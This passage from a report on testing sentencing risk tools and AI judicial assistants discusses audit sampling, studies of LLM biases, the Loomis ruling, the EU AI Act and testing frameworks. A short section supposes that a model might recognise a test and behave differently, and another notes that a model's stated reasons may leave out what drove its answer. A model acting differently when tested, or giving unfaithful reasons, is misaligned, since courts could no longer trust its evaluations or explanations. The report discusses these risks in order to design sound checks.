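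A trial should therefore record who opens the tool and when. Otherwise, a court could conclude that the tool doesn't help when people just didn't use it. The trial also shouldn't rely on a survey of interest to predict use, since these defenders would have reported strong interest.

### What the AI pilots of 2026 measure

Pilots of AI assistants for judges have so far measured less than the bail trial did. The Los Angeles court's test of one such assistant, Learned Hand, on closed cases is closer to a shadow trial than to a field trial. It can show whether the assistant's drafts reach the same results as the judges and cite real cases, but not how judges would use the drafts.

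England's ministers presented their planned assistants for the Crown Court as a response to delays, which suggests that time saved will be the main measure of success. Time saved is a poor measure on its own, though it matters to a defendant waiting in jail for trial. Suppose an assistant saves a judge 20 minutes on each of ten files a week, but leaves an important fact out of one summary in 50. A log of working hours would show that the court gains more than three hours a week, but not that about once every five weeks a judge reads a summary that omits something like the burglar's job.

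A better pilot would not be hard to design. The judge would use the assistant for a randomly chosen half of the new files and work without it on the rest. Experienced lawyers who don't know which cases involved the assistant would then compare the judge's written reasons with the original file and count missing or invented facts. The court would also record the sentence and the time each case took, including time spent correcting the draft. England is in a good position to do this because the government announced the assistants before anyone had built them.

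The Public Safety Assessment's points table could stay the same throughout the Dane County trial, but companies replace their language models every few months, and Learned Hand combines models from three companies. A trial as long as Dane County's would report its results years after the product had changed substantially. Pilots of these assistants therefore need outcomes that researchers can count within weeks, and a record of which version produced each draft.

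### Whether it is fair to randomise advice

In a trial like Dane County's, the same commissioner can treat two people with the same record differently because one has an even case number. In the final results, about 13 in every 100 people with a score of 5 for new crime got cash bail because of the printout. In a sentencing trial, the difference could be months in prison. Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike, and defendants, unlike patients in a drug trial, usually can't decline to take part.

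The usual reply is that a court adopting an untested tool is also experimenting, but on every defendant at once, without a comparison group and often without keeping the records needed to show what happened. OxRec was introduced this way into more than 43,000 reports a year. If nobody knows whether the advice helps or harms, a lottery puts neither group at a known disadvantage and exposes only half as many people to a tool that may be faulty. Defendants already face a lottery over which judge they get, as the wide differences between Virginia's judges show.

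This reply is convincing if the court would otherwise give the tool to everyone, but not if it would otherwise leave the tool out, because then the trial itself introduces the risk. In that case, the court needs a reason to think the tool might help, which a shadow trial and a local validation can provide without affecting anyone's sentence. The existing inequality between judges is a weak justification for the trial, since a court ought to be reducing that inequality.

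Some designs make the inequality easier to accept. If a county can afford to train only half of its courts in the first year, drawing lots for who goes first is at least as fair as choosing the courts with the best-connected judges. Randomising whole courts also gives everyone in the same courtroom the same procedure. Even a trial that tests only advice recommending leniency could disadvantage defendants who get no recommendation, because judges in Virginia appear to have read a missing recommendation as a warning.

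An outside ethics board should review the plan, as Harvard's did for Dane County. At sentencing, that is probably not enough, because a person who serves six unnecessary months can't get them back. Judges could also write down a provisional sentence before opening the score. The court would then have a record of which sentences the score had changed, and could commit in advance to reopening them if the tool proved faulty. The Dutch authorities have no such record for the people OxRec assessed.

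## Random tests and repeated audits

The bail trial in Dane County took more than six years to produce its final results, while a court can recalculate a risk score in a few minutes, before any judge relies on the tool. A random test is narrower than a trial because it checks the tool's output and the people who review it but can't show whether sentences improve.

### Four tests a court could order

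| Test | What the tester does | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculation | Draws finished assessments at random and works out the scores again | Software faults, typing errors, facts from another person's file | A bad formula that the software follows correctly |
| Rerun | Puts the same file through the tool many times | Answers that depend on chance | A mistake the tool makes every time |
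| Irrelevant change | Alters one fact that should not matter, such as a name or the order of the documents | The influence of that fact | The influence of facts the tester didn't think to alter |
| Planted error | Puts a known mistake into the tool's output and passes it to the usual reviewers | Reviewers who don't check | Weak checking of other kinds of mistake |

A tester can recalculate a score from the answers on the form or from the court's own records. Using the answers is enough to test the software, and would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. Using the records takes longer but also tests the answers, so it would reveal that the missed court date in the burglar's file belongs to another man.

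The recalculation should also cover the final conclusion that reaches the judge. The manuals for the Dutch probation service's sexual-offence tools require a combined score when an officer uses more than one. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the software scores each tool correctly but doesn't calculate the combined score, so officers may combine the results incorrectly. Checking each tool's score separately would miss this error.

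A points table always gives the same score for the same answers, so rerunning it is only useful if a second officer fills in the form. A language model's answers usually involve some randomness, and two matching answers are weak evidence that the model is consistent. A model that recommends prison in 90% of runs and probation in the other 10% will give the same answer twice 82% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer answer at least once.

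### How many cases to check

That figure of 29 comes from a formula that also gives the sample size for a recalculation. If a share p of a tool's outputs is wrong, a randomly drawn case is right with probability 1 − p, and all of n cases are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
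| --- | --- |
| 25% | 11 |
| 21% | 13 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 25% row uses the rounded OxRec figure from the press release by the Dutch inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), and the 21% row uses the simulation result from its full report. For violent reoffending, the share was about 6%, and the tester would have needed about 50.

But these shares count only people placed in the wrong risk band. The inspectors found that OxRec's percentage was never exactly right, although some of the differences rounded to zero. A tester who compared percentages would have needed far fewer files. Even if the difference had been visible in only half the files, checking five would have given a 97% chance of finding it. Testers should therefore compare the most exact output the tool produces, even if the judge sees only a risk band such as "medium".

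The formula assumes that the draws are independent. Suppose one of a county's 20 probation officers misreads a question and gets every form wrong, while the others make no mistakes. If all the officers handle equal numbers of cases, 5% of forms are wrong, and a random sample of 59 forms from the whole county has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong form. If the tester instead picks one officer at random and takes all 59 forms from that officer's drawer, the chance of finding a wrong form is only 5%.

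The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every error. Testers who miss half of the errors need 119 cases instead of 59 to detect a 5% error rate. Recalculating a score from a points table catches almost every error, but checking a language model's summary requires the tester to compare every statement with the file. The formula covers invented convictions, nonexistent precedents and sentences above the legal maximum, but not the choice of 18 months over 15, because there is no right answer to compare that choice with.

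### What a clean sample shows

A court that finds no errors in 59 cases can put a ceiling of about 5% on the tool's error rate, but it cannot conclude that the tool makes no errors. A tool with an error rate above 5% would produce 59 cases without an error less than 5% of the time. The ceiling is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of cases checked, so 300 cases without an error would lower it to about 1%. At the Dutch volume of about 43,500 reports a year, a 1% error rate would still mean about 435 faulty reports a year.

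One error in 59 cases raises the ceiling on the error rate to about 8%, but the error's cause matters more than the count. A typing mistake may affect only one defendant, but if the software gives an answer the wrong weight, the error affects every defendant with that answer, and the court should stop using the score until someone has corrected the weight.

Small groups need samples of their own. OxRec did not take severe mental illness into account. If 3% of the people it assessed had such an illness, a random sample of 59 would have had about a one-in-six chance of including none of them.

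Or take a fault that affects a fifth of women's scores and nobody else's, in a court where one defendant in ten is a woman. Only 2% of all scores are wrong, so a tester who draws from the whole caseload needs 149 cases for a 95% chance of finding an error. Drawing only from women's files takes 14. (To estimate the overall error rate afterwards, the tester has to weight each group by its real share of the caseload.)

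### Language models and irrelevant facts

A tester can check whether a language model responds to a defendant's name by changing the name in a copy of the file and comparing the results. A single pair of runs isn't enough, because the answers may differ by chance. If the proposed sentences for one file typically vary by three months around their average, the tester needs about 140 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-month shift. Those 280 runs are much easier to obtain than 280 extra defendants in a field trial. The tester should also use several different files, since a name might matter in a burglary case but not in a fraud case.

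*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) shows how much answers can vary. Liu gave invented cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), aiming for ten usable answers to each version of a case. In an employment discrimination case, Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. They averaged $74.5 million against a prestigious company and $24.3 million against an ordinary one, a ratio of about three, which matches the human benchmark.

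But the $325 million award must have been one of the ten against the prestigious company, because it alone would have raised the other average above $24.3 million. Without it, the ratio falls to about two. Ten runs are too few when a single answer can change the result this much.

#### A roll of the dice

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment in which German legal professionals rolled dice before sentencing a shoplifter. The researchers tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. They gave it the total of two dice and asked for a sentence between three and nine months, repeating this 500 times for each total.

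The average implied sentence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12, a difference of about two weeks. Between totals of 3 and 9, the two used in the German experiment, Jev's average differed by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for the legal professionals. The dice therefore affected Jev much less than they affected people, though two weeks is still a long time to spend in jail because of a dice roll.

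Jev's chosen answers were steadier than its probabilities. In a task about risky options, when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains, Jev chose the safe option only slightly less often (97% of the time, down from 100%), but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by about 34 percentage points. A tester who recorded only the choices would have missed most of this effect, a serious omission when testing a risk score, because the probability is the output.

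In another task, reversing the order of the two possible answers cut the share of responses that chose the more beneficial one from 99.6% to 65.6%. A court whose form lists prison before probation should therefore also test the system with probation listed first. The researchers also varied customers' names, ethnicity and gender in a pricing task and found only small differences across 25,000 responses. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to sentencing, which is a very different task.

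#### The order of the evidence

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases, with the incriminating evidence either before or after the exonerating evidence. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had rated the same cases in an earlier experiment.

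| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference | Difference with an interim rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Its difference of 0.23 could partly reflect a slightly uneven mix of cases, but the effect over all its runs was too large to attribute to chance. Asking for an additional rating halfway through widened the gap for both models and the human participants (last column). A court that asks an assistant for a preliminary view before adding the defence's documents may increase the effect of evidence order in the same way.

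The researchers tried telling the models to answer as an impartial legal expert, to reason slowly and carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating, but none of the three instructions removed the effect. The instruction to reason carefully reduced it by 0.32 points in GPT-4o but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2, and the instruction to justify the rating increased it by 0.39 points in GPT-5.2. A better precaution is to run each file in both orders and warn the judge when the results differ.

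#### Sympathetic defendants and victims

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal in a war-crimes case. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others about one who publicly mocked the tribunal. The difference had no bearing on the legal question, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often.

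GPT-4o showed no such effect in 100 runs, and neither did o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. The results for two other models depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. GPT-4.1 favoured the sympathetic defendant at one temperature but not at another. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature and showed no effect at the other.

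Some of these effects may be luck. The researchers ran 14 further tests after the original one. At the usual 5% threshold, 14 independent tests have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm. Llama 4 Scout's result is harder to attribute to luck because it appeared at both temperatures.

GPT-4o received summaries of the longest documents, but this is unlikely to explain its null results. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising may have removed the sympathetic details, which appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs. GPT-4o received those documents in full.

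When GPT-4o was asked to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the way the documents portrayed the defendant did affect its answers. A court therefore has to test a model with the instructions and settings its judges will use.

Liu tested sympathy for victims. All five models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with about 0.5 points higher for people. People also tend to rate a victim of sexual assault lower if she had earlier agreed to intimacy, but Liu found no such penalty in any model.

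That second result is weak because only the two ChatGPT models gave usable answers to both versions of the story. Their average was the maximum of nine points each time, so the scale could not show a difference. DeepSeek and Gemini gave usable answers to the version with earlier consent but not to the other. A tester should record that as a difference too, because a judge would get help with one case but not the other.

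The defendant's occupation had no consistent effect on sentences for embezzlement. DeepSeek gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist. For Gemini and the two ChatGPT models, the differences were about three months or less and went in both directions. Claude gave no usable sentences.

Before running any of these tests, someone has to decide which facts are irrelevant. Remorse had no bearing on the war-crimes appeal, which depended on a point of law. But many courts accept remorse as a reason for a shorter sentence, so a model that ignored it at sentencing might be making a mistake.

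### Familiar cases and recognisable tests

A model may do better in a test than in daily use if the test resembles something in its training data. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a famous puzzle, which asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered correctly in all 500 runs, but answered a reworded version incorrectly in all 500. Across 30 puzzles of this kind, it broke the rule in 54% of responses.

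Published judgments are poor test material for a language model because it may have been trained on both the cases and their outcomes. Recent files from the court's own archive are better.

A model could also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. There is little evidence on this from legal tasks. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to imagine it was a subject in a social science experiment, and its decisions followed the same pattern as before. But this was one older model responding to an instruction, and a newer model that noticed a test unprompted might react differently. A court can lower the risk by giving its test files the same forms and layout as ordinary ones and sending them through the normal queue.

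### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Courts often rely on a clerk, probation officer or judge to catch a tool's mistakes. To find out how well this works, a tester can copy some closed files, change the names, and add one known mistake, such as an extra conviction or a missing job, to each AI summary. Reviewers then receive these summaries mixed with correct ones, so the tester can also see how often they report mistakes that aren't there.

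If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 70%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many genuine errors they miss. If the same reviewers found 21 genuine errors in last month's summaries, there were probably about 21 / 0.7 = 30 in total, so they missed about nine.

Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as genuine ones. An omission is probably harder to notice than an invented fact, so the tester should plant both and calculate a separate detection rate for each. Reviewers will read more carefully if they know a test is under way, so the court can announce that errors will be planted during the year but not say when. It should never plant them in live cases, because an error that slipped through could affect someone's sentence.

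### Testing again after a change

A tool that passes a test today may fail it after the next update. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* recommends verifying the software again after every change, and regularly validating and retraining the tools. Even a repair can introduce a fault, as would have happened if only OxRec's swapped formulas had been corrected.

A new version of a language model can also change the effect of old instructions. Telling GPT-4o to be ready to justify its ratings made no reliable difference to the order effect, but the same instruction made the effect worse in GPT-5.2. A court that had approved the instruction for the first model would have needed to test it again with the second. For each update, the tester can run a fixed set of files through both versions and compare the results. The tester should also include some new files, in case the developer has tuned the model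 to the fixed set.

A tool can also become less accurate without any change to its software. If police start sending people with minor drug offences to treatment instead of court, the defendants who remain may reoffend more often than people with the same scores used to. Recalculating the scores would not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic has not changed. The court would have to compare predictions with outcomes again, and it would need to wait about two years for the new outcomes.

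How often a court should test depends on how long it is willing to let a fault continue. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, testing 20 random cases a month gives a 64% chance of finding it within the first month and a 95% chance within three months. At the Dutch volume, about 540 faulty reports would have gone out in those three months. That is a lot, but OxRec's software faults lasted more than seven years.

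### Records that make a test repeatable

Rerunning an old assessment requires the material that went into it. Villasenor and Foggo recommend keeping a snapshot of every assessment that includes general data (such as the local reoffending rate at the time), the defendant's own data, and the algorithm as it stood that day. Together, these should reproduce the original score exactly.

The snapshots would need little storage. Villasenor and Foggo estimate that 100 pieces of information would take about 4,000 bytes, so a year of Dutch reports would need about 174 megabytes, plus a copy of each version of the algorithm. They suggest attaching the snapshot to the pre-sentence report as a digital appendix, encrypted to protect the company's trade secrets.

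The 2020 proposal is harder to apply to a language model that runs on a company's computers. The court can save the documents in the order the model received them, along with the instructions, settings, version name and output. But it can't rerun the model if the company has withdrawn that version, so it would need a contract that keeps the version available for as long as the defendant can appeal. Even then, a rerun might give a different answer, so the tester would have to repeat it many times and see whether the original answer falls within the normal range.

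Villasenor and Foggo also propose a principle of consistency, under which people with essentially the same profile should not get materially different scores at different times. In their example, a tool scores a defendant as high risk in March. By October the algorithm has improved, and it scores someone with an identical profile as medium risk. They argue that the first defendant should be able to seek relief because the earlier score was inaccurate.

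Villasenor and Foggo don't expect courts to recalculate every old score after every small update, because with a tool that changes every few days the work would never end. They would have courts do so only after major changes, such as the repair of a flaw that overstated risk. One objection is that human assessments were inconsistent too, and courts did not go back over those. They reply that digital records make inconsistencies much easier to find, and that courts should not ignore glaring ones just because nobody could have found them before.

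Checking consistency requires only a log of inputs and outputs, so the company doesn't have to reveal its formula. For a points table, the log can also be used to check the whole caseload without any extra tests, because if two people have the same answers but different scores, the tool has a fault or has been changed. This check would not have exposed OxRec's swap, which from the first day gave the same wrong result to everyone with the same answers.

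A log would still be useful once someone had found the swap. If the Dutch service has kept the answers to OxRec's thirteen questions, it could recalculate the old estimates and identify the people whose risk band was too high. Defence lawyers would then know which cases to look at again, though not whose sentence would have been different.

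## What courts and laws now require

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, even though the formula behind them is secret and no one had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders. It is the best-known American decision on risk scores at sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017, and it still applies in Wisconsin. Some other rules call for more testing, but most of them are voluntary or not yet in force.

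### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account.

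Loomis's pre-sentence report rated him high risk on all three COMPAS scales, which cover misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them in sentencing anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

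Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A defence expert testified that courts didn't know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused, saying he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

### What the court allowed

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedures. He said he could not check whether the court was sentencing him on accurate information, because the formula was secret, and that the score denied him an individual sentence, because it described a group. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

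On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers printed in his report, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. Such a list would let the burglar's lawyer find the missed court date that belongs to another man. It would not have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, which produced wrong results from correct answers.

The court also held that a sentence is individual enough if the score is only one factor among several. Wisconsin's prison service expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. The justices accepted the tool's use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court could not settle the matter because the formula was secret.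 It still concluded that using sex made the scores more accurate.

Judges in Wisconsin may consider COMPAS scores, but they may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

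These limits are hard to apply together. If the burglar's judge has to choose between prison and probation, the judge may use the score to help decide whether probation would be safe. If the answer is no, the burglar goes to prison, a decision the score is not supposed to determine. Requiring judges to give independent reasons doesn't solve this. A judge who moved from probation to 18 months after reading the score could truthfully cite the burglar's two convictions, and an appeal court would have no way of knowing that the score had changed the sentence. In Dane County, researchers needed random assignment to find out how the scores changed decisions.

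The pre-sentence report must list the limits and should also give the judge five cautions:

- The company has invoked its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- COMPAS scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk.
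- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the prison service's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to keep the list of cautions current, for instance by changing the fourth once a Wisconsin study was complete. In effect, a judge who reads the list learns that the tool has not passed the checks in the proposal, but is still allowed to consider its score.

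### Warnings without the means to act on them

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, partly because the court had struggled to understand the tool. Even after written briefs and long oral arguments, she wrote, the "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although the court "needed all the help it could get". She wanted sentencing judges to state on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to each defendant. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, also writing separately, stressed that the court had allowed judges to consider the scores, not to rely on them. A judge's written reasons rarely show whether the judge considered a score or relied on it.

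*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the cautions are unlikely to work. The cautions don't indicate how serious the criticisms of COMPAS are or name the studies, so a judge can't tell how much to discount a score. Judges also can't examine a secret formula, and some legislatures and professional bodies encourage them to use the tools. A high score may still anchor a judge's decision after the judge has read the cautions. The comment recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods or restricting their use until more studies exist.

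The majority opinion supports this criticism. It describes a 2007 study for California's prison service that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, and a 2010 study for the same service that found COMPAS reliable, although the scale for violence fell short of the usual standard. In a footnote, the justices say they are "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of such research. A trial judge who gets one sentence about these studies is unlikely to be able to weigh them when a supreme court with full briefing could not.

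Actual reoffending rates would be more useful to judges than general cautions. If a judge saw that 70% of people given a 90% chance of reoffending had done so, the judge would know how far to lower the estimate. Idaho law already required something similar in 2016. Pre-sentence reports on people going to prison, and on some people getting probation, had to include current reoffending rates for low-, moderate- and high-risk offenders.

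### Looser rules than at a trial

Loomis also argued that COMPAS could not have passed the test for scientific evidence at a trial. The court didn't consider whether he was right, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. Judges in federal courts and many states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) in deciding whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. They ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. These questions are similar to the ones in the proposal. A court would ask them about a laboratory method used at trial to link the burglar to the broken window, but not about the risk score in his pre-sentence report.

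Sentencing judges have had more freedom than trial courts in what evidence they consider since at least *Williams v. New York* (1949), in which the US Supreme Court explained why they need it. A trial decides only whether the defendant is guilty, and strict rules keep juries from convicting on hearsay or irrelevant facts. A sentencing judge must choose a punishment that suits the person, and needs the fullest possible information about that person's life. Much of this information comes from probation officers' interviews with people who never testify, so trial rules would exclude a lot of it, including facts that help the defendant.

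This reasoning applies better to an interview than to a formula. A judge can use ordinary experience to decide how much weight to give an employer's good opinion of the burglar, but nobody can tell from a score alone whether the tool that produced it works.

Defendants have some protection against factual errors in sentencing. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that rested partly on a confidential report the defence had not seen. Wisconsin's courts extended the principle to lesser penalties, so defendants there can read and dispute their pre-sentence reports. But these rulings don't require anyone to show that a tool predicts well.

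Other state courts have reached similar results. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), Indiana's Supreme Court encouraged judges to use risk tools but held that a score should not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or determine the overall length of a sentence. A score can help a judge decide how someone serves the sentence. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), Michigan's Court of Appeals rejected a due process challenge to COMPAS. Villasenor and Foggo discuss *Younglove* with *Loomis* and *Malenchik* as a key case on algorithmic risk scores.

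### Rules that call for validated tools

The Model Penal Code is a template for state legislatures written by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. The institute's members approved a new part on sentencing in 2017. Villasenor and Foggo report that under the proposed final draft, a sentencing commission would develop risk instruments and could build them into the state's guidelines once they "prove sufficiently reliable". The clause requires evidence of reliability but doesn't define "sufficiently", so one commission could accept an AUC of 0.68 and another could reject it. The clause also has no legal force unless a state adopts it.

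Some states have written risk tools into their laws. The Wisconsin court listed several such statutes as they stood in 2016, and legislatures may have amended them since. Kentucky required judges to consider the results of a defendant's risk assessment. Ohio required its prison department to select a single "validated" tool for sentencing and other purposes.

California's guidance, the California Rules of Court's *Standard 4.35. Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025), is more detailed but does not bind judges. It took effect in 2018 and repeats the Wisconsin limits on deciding who goes to prison and for how long, but explains them more clearly. A score may help a judge assess whether someone is suitable for probation, but once the judge has decided against probation, the score should not affect the length of the prison term. Judges also shouldn't assume that a "high" score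 makes someone unsuitable for probation, because high-risk people may benefit most from supervision.

Under the standard, a risk tool "should be validated", but the definition of that word only requires research showing that the tool is accurate for the population on which researchers validated it, which may not be the population of the county that uses it. OxRec could have met this definition with its Swedish results alone. Under the standard, judges should also consider whether a tool has been validated on a relevant population, but only if the probation report or a lawyer raises the point.

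The standard recommends validating a tool on a relevant population and revalidating it whenever its risk factors change. Under this advice, Virginia's commission would have had to revalidate its worksheet after dropping employment and marital status. The standard also recommends training for sentencing judges.

The Council of State Governments Justice Center has stricter guidelines on performance. It calls on agencies to evaluate a tool locally, meet minimum thresholds on assessments completed in the field, and keep checking quality afterwards. Testing on real assessments is valuable because it includes the mistakes that officers and software make, which the Dutch validation of OxRec did not include.

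### The EU AI Act and the argument over OxRec

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law with strict duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that authorities use to assess how likely someone is to offend or reoffend, and AI that helps a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The second group would include a language model that proposes criminal sentences.

*Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026), an article in a Dutch law journal, outlines the duties under the EU AI Act, which cover risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and security. The system must also be sufficiently accurate and robust. Developers must test a high-risk system before release, against measures chosen in advance, and monitor it afterwards. A tool that assessed defendants without any final human judgement could be illegal altogether.

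These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, they will apply only to AI, and lawyers disagree about whether a simple risk score is AI. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The system may keep learning after release but doesn't have to. The Dutch inspectors and the probation service agreed that OxRec doesn't keep learning, but disagreed about whether it infers anything. The inspectors concluded that it does. Its developers had fitted it to the records of past prisoners, labelled by whether and when each one reoffended, which is also how developers train many machine-learning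 models.

Bijlsma and colleagues find this convincing at first sight but consider two objections. One is that the European Commission's guidelines exempt very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. OxRec doesn't seem to qualify for this exemption, because no such rule of thumb could approximate its results.

The more serious objection is that OxRec is ordinary statistics. People chose its factors and decided how they fit together, and the computer only worked out the weights. A neural network could learn from the data that, say, young defendants with many convictions form a separate risk group. But a common kind of spam filter also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues therefore see no difference in principle between statistics and machine learning.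 They think a narrower reading of "infers" is still defensible, and that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

The inspectors treated three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, as outside the Act because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this reasoning too, because these tools also rest on statistical research and the exemption for human-made rules seems intended for tasks such as sorting a database. The Act does not apply, though, if an officer fills in a tool on paper, because no machine is involved.

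The same uncertainty would affect the invented three-item instrument. It may count as AI if its makers derived the points from data and software adds them up, but probably not if a committee chose the same points or the probation officer adds them up by hand. The burglar would get three points in each case. An agency could avoid the Act's duties by moving a tool from a computer to a paper form, where arithmetic mistakes are more likely.

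A broad definition would also cause problems. Schools, banks and hospitals use the same statistical methods to predict who will drop out, repay a loan or develop heart disease, and Bijlsma and colleagues warn that the Act could become a general law on statistics. For sentencing, lawmakers could avoid the argument over definitions by regulating how a tool is used instead of the technology behind it. Any score that a judge uses to assess how likely a defendant is to reoffend would then need the same tests, however the agency calculates it.

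### Recommendations in Ontario and the United States

Canada has no comprehensive legal framework for AI in criminal justice. The Law Commission of Ontario's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), published on 22 October, sets out how Ontario could create one. The commission's *Project Overview* lists provincial legislation, a public register of AI systems, standardised assessments of those systems' risks and a dedicated supervisory body among its main recommendations. The commission also wants accused people and their lawyers to have meaningful access to justice in cases involving AI. Since Canadian criminal courts don't yet use AI-enabled risk tools, Ontario could set its conditions before judges start relying on them.

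The Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan American organisation, has produced a more detailed procedure. Its AI task force, chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, includes technology developers, police executives and formerly incarcerated people. The task force published general principles in October 2025. The council's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) introduces a guide for putting those principles into practice and warns agencies not to rely solely on vendors' claims.

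Under the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), an agency first rules out prohibited uses, such as a system that decides sentences without the possibility of substantial human review. Any system that influences sentencing counts as "substantial risk". The agency then answers five questions about how complex the system is, including whether someone can trace each step and whether the same input always gives the same output. A language model does badly on both of these, while a points table does well, so the language model needs more extensive testing.

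For complex systems, the agency should also require the vendor to supply plain-language reasons for each output. This requirement could do harm if the system is a language model, because the reasons it gives may leave out what produced the answer.

Before a substantial-risk system goes into full use, experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency should validate it on representative data. The agency should then run a pilot of at least six months in its own setting, compare the results with its usual practice, and formally decide whether to continue. It should repeat the whole assessment every year, and immediately after a major update, a new use or evidence of errors. The recommended contract terms would require validation after each update and let the agency refuse an update that changes the level of risk. A court could then keep a tested version of a language model until someone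 had checked its replacement.

This procedure comes closest to the proposal, but the pilot doesn't have to assign cases at random, so an agency could attribute the effects of other changes to the tool. Six months would have been long enough to see the tool's influence fade in Travis County, but not in Virginia.

The framework is also partly circular. An agency should generally avoid a high-risk system unless it offers substantial benefits, and evidence of those benefits is supposed to come from pilots or independent research. If a tool is new, another court has to use it first, or the agency has to document why it is proceeding without such evidence.

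The framework is voluntary and covers only automated systems, so a worksheet that an officer completes by hand could fall outside it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) shows how to apply it to police report-writing software, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and prison classification, but includes no case about a judge or a sentencing tool.

### How the rules compare with the proposed checks

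The table shows how far the main rules and recommendations cover the three checks, and whether they call for repeat testing. The Wisconsin ruling, the California standard and the EU Act do not require anyone to run a randomised trial or recalculate a random sample of scores.

| Rule or recommendation | Status in December 2026 | Understanding | Field trial | Random test | Re-testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
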